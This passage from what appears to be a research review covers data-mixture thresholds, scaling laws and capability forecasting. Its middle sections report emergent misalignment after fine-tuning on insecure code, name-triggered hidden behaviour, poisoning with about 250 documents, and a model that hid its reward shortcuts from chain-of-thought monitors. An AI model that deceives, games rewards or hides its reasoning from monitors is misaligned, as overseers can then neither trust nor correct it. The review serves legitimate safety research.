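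The observed rise is also slower than the theory predicts. Since the biographies need only about a tenth of the small model's capacity, an ideal model would go from recalling none of them at a ratio of 30% to recalling all of them at about 33%. The real model recalled 58% of them at a ratio of 45%. The theory gives a good reason to expect a threshold, but real models clearly learn much less efficiently than the ideal model it assumes.

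### Fewer facts or shorter ones

The formula implies that a model can learn more from a source if the developer removes part of it. Halving the number of people in the biographies makes each one appear twice as often at the same mixing ratio, which doubles p and halves the critical value of r/(1 − r).

Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model and a mixing ratio of 20%. The scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including the ones they removed, so the last column gives the highest possible score.

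| People kept | Facts recalled | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 62.5% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 56.3% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 25% |

Cutting the number of people from 800,000 to 720,000 makes each biography only 11% more common, but raises recall from 1% to 40%. This is the paper's clearest example of a small change in the data with a large effect, though it compares single runs. It also agrees with the theory. If the cutoff at a ratio of 20% is between 720,000 and 800,000 people, the critical ratio for the full set should be 29% to 31%, and the model failed with the full set at 30% and succeeded at 40%. The formula therefore seems to predict the effect of the number of facts better than the effect of model size.

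Simply raising the share of biographies would have been a worse choice. At 30%, the model still recalled almost none of the full set, and its average score on five general tests was 2.1 points lower than when it was trained without biographies.

Rewriting facts in fewer words has a similar effect, because more facts fit into the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tried this with the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, plus ten paraphrases of each. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture with 10% biographies, and added short lines with only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original biography text, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as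 many.

Some of this gain may come from the short lines being easier to learn from, as well as more frequent, because they contain exactly the birth dates being tested and very little else. Removing half of the Wikipedia biographies avoids this problem, and it also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

### Too little room or too little time

The capacity theory describes a model that has finished learning. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) argues that the thresholds depend on the speed of learning instead. In this account, a skill requires several attention heads to take on the right roles at the same time, and having only some of them in place barely helps the network. Text that uses the skill pushes the heads toward those roles, while the rest of training pulls them back. If such text is too rare, the push is always weaker than the pull, and the model never learns the skill.

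Dong mixed passages with repeated tokens into ordinary text and checked whether the model learned to continue a repetition. It did in all 10 runs above a threshold concentration of these passages and in none of the 12 runs below it. Above the threshold, the speed of learning grows as some power of the distance from it. If the power is 1, halving the distance doubles the training time needed, so learning takes extremely long near the threshold. Gu and colleagues found a similarly rapid increase in training time as they lowered the mixing ratio.

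Timing mattered in Dong's experiments too. When a model trained on plain text for too long before the repeated passages appeared, it never learned the skill, even though its validation loss fell smoothly throughout. A theory based only on final capacity cannot explain this effect. However, Dong studied copying rather than factual recall, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The theory also depends on an unproved assumption about the randomness of training.

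Results from the largest models in Gu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that capacity isn't the whole explanation. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed a threshold even though it had only 10,000 people to learn about, which should take up a tiny fraction of its capacity. It had trained on 1 billion tokens, or about one for every seven parameters, so web text seems unlikely to have filled it. Slow learning is a more natural explanation. The experiments on the largest models are therefore weak evidence for the capacity theory, although they show the same kind of curve.

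### Smooth laws for mixtures

Most other work on mixtures has found smooth responses. A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the shares of its data sources. In an early one, by Ye and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove changes exponentially with the shares, so the formula has no threshold. With two sources, if going from 10% to 11% code lowers that part of the loss on code by 2%, going from 11% to 12% also lowers it by 2%.

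In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) compared several such laws on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different random mixture of 17 sources. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the loss of the others. The exponential law's predictions were off by 7.0% on average, an earlier additive law's by 2.2%, and their own law's by 1.5%.

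Dai and Zheng start from the same idea as the threshold theory, that sources compete for limited capacity. But they assume that each source contains skills ranging from very common to very rare, as in the quantization model, so the model learns a few more skills at a time as a source's share grows.

Suppose, as in the biographies with unequal frequencies, that the k-th most common fact in a source has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. A model learns every fact whose frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold. If the developer doubles the source's share, the model also learns facts that are half as common within the source, and the number of learned facts rises by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59. Each fact still has its own threshold for the source's share, but the total number learned grows smoothly as that share increases.

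Two of the researchers behind the biographies have used the same reasoning to derive a smooth law. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, predict the loss as

loss = C + the sum of K/(s^a × M^b) over several kinds of content

Here, s is the share of one kind of content in the mixture, M is the size of the model, and K, a and b are constants fitted separately for each kind. The law was fitted to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, then used to choose a mixture for one with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion were active per token. The chosen mixture improved test scores by up to 3% over mixtures from earlier methods. But the derivation assumes that the shares change only slightly between mixtures, so the law is of little use for predicting what happens when a source goes from almost absent to common.

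The best mixture also depends on scale. Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and factual text. The largest model's improvement over the smallest was 2.4 times the middle model's on mathematics and 4.3 times on factual text. Factual knowledge therefore benefited more from the last increase in size, which is consistent with the capacity theory. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) likewise reports that letting the effects of model size and training length depend on the mixture often improved predictions a lot.

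Experiments with small shares of specialised data have also found gradual effects. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% drawn from a set of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each set had only 300 million tokens, so the 5% mixture repeated it about 33 times. After fine-tuning on the same set, models pretrained with some of that data had up to 2% lower loss on held-out text of the same kind than models pretrained without it.

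The best share fell as training got longer. For music notation, 10% worked best for runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, while 2% was best beyond 240 billion, because too much repetition led to overfitting. A formula fitted to shares of up to 5% correctly forecast that a model with 10% would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) also fits a law to small repeated datasets, and reports that a formula that treats all tokens as interchangeable fails completely.

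None of these results rules out a threshold for a particular fact or skill. They measure the average loss on a whole source, and the effect of a sudden change in a small part of that source could easily fall within a formula's 1.5% error. A mixing law can therefore be accurate enough for choosing a mixture but still fail to predict that the model will know nothing about some rare subject.

### Real facts and larger models

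Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be harder to see in real datasets, because facts in a source such as Wikipedia vary widely in frequency and difficulty. They tested published models on PopQA, which has 14,000 questions with answers from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate roughly how often each fact appears in training text. For each model they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this popularity generally fell as a power law in model size.

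This supports the predicted trend but provides little evidence on whether the change is abrupt. If accuracy rose gradually with both popularity and model size, the popularity needed to reach 60% would also fall as models grew. The relation is imprecise, too. When Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

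A larger survey of models shows mostly gradual change. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Overall accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size. Li likens the rise in accuracy at each level to a step at a particular model size, but even the steepest rise was only about 30 points per tenfold increase. The levels are also partly circular, since they depend on which of six reference models could answer each question. The tested models had different training data, which would make any threshold they shared look more gradual.

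Repetition across sources should soften thresholds further. Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that web text contains none of the facts in the biographies, but most facts in an encyclopedia appear elsewhere too. Suppose that in every billion training tokens, a fact appears 9 times in web text and once in an encyclopedia that makes up 1% of the mixture. Doubling the encyclopedia's share raises the total only from 10 to about 11. Dai and Zheng make the same point about skills, which react less to a change in the mixture when several sources share them. A jump is therefore most likely for material that only one source contains, such as a company's private documents or a rare language.

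Accuracy can rise smoothly with repetition, even for invented facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about made-up facts. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The 70-million-parameter model still hadn't learned biographies after 3,000 exposures, so whether a model learns a fact doesn't depend only on the number of exposures. Models also keep learning some facts and forgetting others throughout pretraining, according to *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing facts through pretraining.

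A model that has not learned a fact may still give a fluent answer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. Models made up plausible details for people who appeared too rarely. A developer who reads a few answers might not notice that a whole data source has had no effect.

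The capacity theory predicts much lower thresholds for larger models. It also implies that the number of times a fact must appear falls rather slowly with model size if developers increase the training text in proportion. A model 22 times as large would need about 42% as many appearances, spread over 22 times as much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found something similar for a planted behavior, which needed about 250 documents at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

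How far the critical ratio falls is much less certain. For the same 320,000 biographies, the predicted exponent gives a ratio of about 0.12% for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the two main experiments, at 70 and 410 million parameters, imply an exponent of at most about 0.8, which would give a ratio of 1% or more. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia made up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. A source that small could be below the critical ratio under either estimate if its facts appeared nowhere else, but nobody has run the experiment on a large enough fully trained model.

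## Whether safety properties are more sensitive than capabilities

Developers usually test for the facts and skills they are trying to teach, but training can also change safety properties as a side effect, and developers may not think to check those. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although no training example expressed such a wish. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not express these wishes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

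In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a wider range of tests. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing 240 neutral sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
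| The eight questions of the 2025 study | – | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| 48 questions fixed in advance | – | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Training on insecure code made the model much more deceptive but hardly affected its refusals, so a developer who tested only refusals would have seen little sign of a problem.

The choice of questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. About 20% of the answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

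### A sharp turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models and reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. In its simplest form, the correction to each matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

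With so few numbers, researchers can follow the direction in which the correction moves. If v_t is the column or row at step t, they compute the cosine of the angle between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t

The value is −1 if training moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns 90 degrees, and 1 if it reverses direction. A sharp turn when misalignment appears would be good evidence of a real transition inside the model.

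A sudden rise in the number of misaligned answers would be weaker evidence, because the count depends on a cutoff. In many of these studies, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|
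| 90 | 0.003% |
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average falls by 15 points in every row, but the count stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that exact-match scores behave the same way.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the turn in the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They found one peak around step 200, but it did not match any change in the misalignment rate. In later rounds of training, the direction swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison is imperfect because the peak seems to come from the smallest type of LoRA correction and the misalignment rates from a larger one. Still, a marker of a real transition should reappear when the same model becomes misaligned again, and this peak did not.

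### Recovery that depended on answer length

Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a misaligned model can recover. Using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, they fine-tuned a model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The misalignment almost disappeared after 40 safe examples and did not return during the second round of risky answers.

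They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They do not explain why length mattered, but 40 long examples may provide more training than 40 short ones because they contain more tokens to learn from.

This shows how easily an irrelevant feature of the data can change a conclusion, but it mostly undermines claims about recovery. The first round of risky advice did make the model misaligned, so answer length alone does not explain the original effect. Rao and colleagues also tested only one base model and measured misalignment with the same eight questions as the 2025 study.

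### Misalignment after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on either secure or insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds for nearly all of them. At regular intervals they had each model complete neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect of insecure code as the gap between the average scores of the secure and insecure models.

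The table lists the five models with a statistically significant gap on at least one seed. The last two columns give the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
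| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

Two of the 12 models became misaligned on both seeds, and 3 more on one seed. The evidence for two distinct outcomes is weak, although these results look like support for the random-draw view. The first Llama-3.1-70B run narrowly missed the 0.05 cutoff for significance, with a p-value of 0.051. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs differed from each other by more than the two Llama runs did, yet both count as misaligned.

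On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, so a developer could often stop training early and keep most of the skill. Betley and colleagues had earlier compared the effect to the delayed generalisation seen in grokking.

A lower learning rate had a similar benefit. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model retained 97.7% of its performance on the task. This supports the tuning view, because changing one hyperparameter removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

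There are two reasons to doubt that early stopping works this well. First, a "safe" checkpoint is only one where the test found no significant gap, and choosing the latest such checkpoint favors those that passed by luck. Second, when given prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the change had probably already happened by the time training was stopped.

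Overtraining also doesn't explain the misalignment caused by training on reckless medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on this data, and all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task was still aligned. This is partly because the sentence test includes questions about human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. Loss of truthfulness, which is further from medicine, affected 7 of the 12 models and usually appeared late, as it did with code.

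### Smooth change with training loss

A real transition should appear as a bend in a plot of misalignment against training loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots this relationship for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4, fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad advice about money, medicine, car repair and chemistry. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the loss fell. If halving the loss lowered the alignment score by 10 points, halving it again would lower it by roughly another 10.

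This suggests a simpler version of the overtraining account. Once a model writes insecure code almost every time, its score on the task can't rise much further, but its training loss can keep falling. If misalignment increases as the loss falls, it will seem to begin after the model has learned the task, even though it has been growing slowly all along.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find training settings that taught the narrow task without the broad misalignment. They varied the learning rate schedule, then searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss was also better aligned. A large alignment gap within such a pair would mean the schedule had led to a better solution. The table shows the largest gap in harmlessness scores, out of 100, on smaller and larger sets of questions.

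| Questions | Largest gap on 24 questions | Largest gap on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (320 in the full set) | 15.7 | 2.1 |
| Everyday requests (200 in the full set) | 18.8 | 4.1 |
| Questions from the original research (24) | 17.0 | – |

Some schedules seem to make a model much safer than others when the test has 24 questions, but the difference nearly vanishes with 200 or more. Each model answered every question at least 50 times, so random sampling of the answers is unlikely to explain gaps of 16 points. The runs probably differ on particular questions, and those differences cancel out over a longer test. Chang and colleagues found something similar for refusals, where runs with similar averages failed on different prompts.

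This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment is less erratic than it first appeared. Rao and colleagues used only eight questions, which could easily make a smooth trend look like a series of jumps. However, all the runs with different schedules used the same model and the same financial advice, so the result may not hold more widely.

Surprisingly, a chemistry dataset of the most upvoted human answers from an online forum also caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Some of the apparent effect of harmful examples may therefore come from narrow fine-tuning in general, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the effect of fine-tuning on secure code.

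### Why studies disagree about model size

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation between size and effect of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. But Turner and colleagues found strong effects in small models. Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones tended to be less misaligned, though the correlation was not statistically significant.

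Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training data. Insecure code had little effect on most models below 70 billion parameters, while bad medical advice misaligned even the smallest model tested. Chua and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gave misaligned answers at most 9% of the time after training on the medical advice.

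The correlation for insecure code depends on models with at least 200 billion parameters, so a study that stops at 32 billion could easily find no correlation. There are few very large models, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, come from the same pretraining. The size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. GPT-OSS-120B showed no effect on either seed, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B-Base showed an effect on one, so the model family probably matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, and counting only the active ones would rank the models very differently.

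Larger models might also look more vulnerable because they learn faster. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 and then trained for another 32 steps. A small model that needs all 40 steps to learn the task isn't overtrained. Separating the effect of size from that of overtraining would require comparing models at the same point in learning rather than after the same number of steps.

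Models with higher initial scores fell further after training on insecure code, but they also tended to fall further after training on secure code. Their initial scores did not predict the difference between the two drops. This counts against the explanation that large models lose more because they are better aligned to begin with and have further to fall.

If the size effect is real, it limits the tuning view. Lourie and colleagues found that poor hyperparameter settings raise the loss less as models grow. A safety property could still become more sensitive to those settings over the same range of sizes, because it can change a lot when the loss hardly does.

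### The same examples in different mixtures

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of a fixed set of examples on a model can depend almost entirely on what else is in the training data. In the experiments described so far, researchers treated each dataset as having its own effect.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. It answered only with more numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered 72% of everyday questions in German when the user's name was Michael,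 and none otherwise.

Earlier research had shown that behaviors can pass from one model to another through unrelated data if the two models start from the same weights. Adding ordinary lists made the effect stronger, which is much more surprising. The extra training steps were not the cause, because training on the 5,000 Michael lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German. Using twenty times as many Michael lists, with no ordinary lists, produced at most 4% German answers.

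When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were Michael lists. It was zero when the data contained only Michael lists or only ordinary ones.

The effect doesn't require a German-speaking teacher or any other second model. In another experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete one from an 1838 book. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The model judging the answers was somewhat lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is very large.

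Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a way of fitting a straight-line relationship that penalises large coefficients. In the Michael lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Let t be the part of the German habit that the model links to the number task, and g the part that it links to the name. With n_p Michael lists and n_c ordinary lists, the best fit makes this sum as small as possible:

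n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

The first term is small when the task and the name together account for the German in the Michael lists. The ordinary lists contain the number task without any German, so linking German to the task increases the loss on them. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the ordinary lists resemble the Michael lists. The constants a and c are penalties for changing the model. c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of the prompt, so relying on it requires a bigger change to the weights.

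At the minimum, n_p(1 − t − g), (a + q·n_c)t and c·g are all equal, which gives

g = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Everyday questions from Michael contain the name but no number task, so g determines how much German appears in the answers. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 Michael lists and closely matching ordinary lists (q = 1), this gives:

| Ordinary lists | Linked to the number task, t | Linked to the name, g |
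|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

The model learns the German habit in every row. Without ordinary lists, it links the habit to continuing lists of numbers, which everyday questions don't involve. Adding enough ordinary lists rules out that explanation and leaves only the name.

The bird names work the same way. If every user who asks for a bird gets an outdated name, the model can learn to use outdated names whenever it answers questions about birds. It links them to Michael only if other users ask the same question and get modern names.

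The match between 76% and the observed 72% means little, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The shape of the curve is a better test. For a fixed total of closely matching lists, the formula predicts a peak at about half Michael lists. The observed peak was at 30%, although it shifted when they repeated the experiment. Under the formula, g also can't exceed about 3% without ordinary lists, but a smaller model from another family learned the habit from 50,000 or more Michael lists alone. The formula helps explain why contrast matters, but it is clearly incomplete. For example, it has no term for the optimiser, even though changing the optimiser could remove the effect entirely.

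The effect is not specific to safety, since Clarke and colleagues also produced it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They found it for misalignment too. Under one system prompt, adding ordinary examples raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. All of the language-model experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

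The data mixing laws from the previous section would probably not reveal such an effect, because they predict the loss on each source, and a model's loss on lists of numbers can be the same whichever language it uses to greet Michael.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Reinforcement learning can change a safety property without any change to the data, if the developer rewards or penalises the wrong thing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* mentions a worry among AI researchers that this monitoring may be fragile to changes in training procedure, data and scale.

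Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect on shortcuts, which are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used related words, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

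If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of about 10%. So the model's vocabulary changed much more than the number of shortcuts it mentioned. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating was becoming rarer when it was becoming more common.

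Google compared this with a similar run that removed the pressure by hiding the written reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in general.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to be much less of a problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares several frontier models and reports that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce how well their reasoning can be monitored. Monitorability seems fragile to training pressure on the reasoning itself rather than to small changes in the training recipe generally.

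### Comparing safety with capability on equal terms

To show that safety properties are more sensitive than capabilities, a study would have to make one change to a training recipe, measure both in the same models, and express the two effects in comparable units, but no study does all three.

Whether safety properties appear more sensitive than capabilities can depend on the units alone. If a change in the recipe lowers a model's refusal rate from 99% to 97% and its programming score from 50% to 48%, both fall by two points, but the number of harmful requests it fails to refuse triples while its programming failures rise by only 4%. One way around this is to divide each effect by the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, which shows whether the change is large compared with chance variation.

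Comparing the published standard deviations would be misleading. Chang and colleagues measured refusals in much smaller models than Madaan and colleagues used for capability tests, and only the smaller models had gone through post-training.

Schreiber and Goldstein come closer, because they measured the task and the misalignment in the same models. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment but only 2.3% of the task performance. However, the model was trained directly on the task and had probably reached its limit there long before training ended, so almost any side effect that was still growing would look far more sensitive by comparison. They also did not report what happened to unrelated capabilities such as mathematics, which would be a fairer comparison for the model's answers to unrelated questions about power or violence.

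*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model of roughly equal capability. This shows that equally capable models can differ in a safety property, but not whether safety properties or capabilities change more when the training recipe changes.

Lu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, with models that finished pretraining on different text. After the same reinforcement learning, two of their models differed by less than a point in arithmetic but by almost 11 points in how much refusal they had lost. Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because arithmetic was the skill being trained. In the GPT-4o experiment, refusal fell by less than a point while the deception score fell by 23. Refusal can therefore be the most fragile property in one experiment and the most stable in another, which makes any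 general claim about "safety" doubtful.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If researchers applied it to skills as well as to misaligned traits, they might be able to compare the sensitivity of both in the same unit.

A direct test would also need far more runs than these studies used. Suppose that the true effects on a safety property and a capability differ by one standard deviation, and that luck affects the two independently. With n runs per recipe, each measured effect has a standard error of √(2/n), and the difference between them has a standard error of 2/√n. An 80% chance of detecting the difference therefore requires

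n = (2.8 × 2)² = 31.4

or 32 runs per recipe. That is out of reach for pretraining a large model. For fine-tuning a small model for 40 steps it would be fairly cheap, but Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds, and Clarke and colleagues usually used three.

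## Whether the next model's capabilities can be predicted

Developers can repeat a short fine-tuning run dozens of times, but they usually train a frontier model only once, so they have to forecast its abilities from smaller or unfinished models. The four views disagree about how accurate these forecasts can be.

If the threshold view is right, scores from models below the threshold are almost useless for predicting the rise, because they look the same whether it is one model away or five. If the scoring view is right, forecasters could find a score that already changes in small models, extrapolate it, and convert the result back to the score that matters. Under the random-draw view, the best possible forecast is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the run will learn the skill, and estimating it takes many runs. Under the tuning view, anyone who tunes the small models properly can forecast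 the loss well, but this predicts a skill only if the skill depends on loss.

### From loss to test scores

The most common method predicts a model's loss, then uses that loss to predict its test results. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted a scaling law for the loss, then converted loss into the average error rate on 17 tests with an exponential curve like the one that Lourie, Hu and Cho later checked. They forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's results from smaller models that together took about a twentieth of its compute. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.

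| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% is off by 32 percentage points. Forecasts of the averages are much more accurate, partly because misses in opposite directions cancel. With 17 independent misses of about 10 points each, the average would typically be off by 2.4 points.

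The 0.05% error was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the smaller models out of the fit, the error grew to 10.6%. They had also chosen tests on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance, so they never had to predict when scores would start to rise. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of a wider set of 46 tests followed a simple curve.

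### Making small models show the skill early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the start of the rise using only models that still scored at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. Their method works backwards from this:

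1. Take checkpoints of a small model that can't yet do the task from a few examples in a prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, D, find the loss E at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C, and extrapolate down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They also discarded later checkpoints to measure how early the forecast would have worked. In the earliest successful forecast for MMLU, the first model to show the skill had 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences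 are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

The tolerance of 0.1 is generous. According to the refitted scaling law from the first section, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens would need almost nine times the compute to lower its loss by that much. Losses on different text aren't directly comparable, and many of the forecasts were closer than 0.1. But a forecast within 0.1 could still misjudge the compute by more than its lead time.

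The checkpoints also came from a single training run, so any luck in that run affects them all. If the random-draw view is right, a run in which the right attention patterns happened to form early would make the forecast for larger models too early.

In a harder case, Snell and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models to forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing that prediction would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

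### Easy and hard questions

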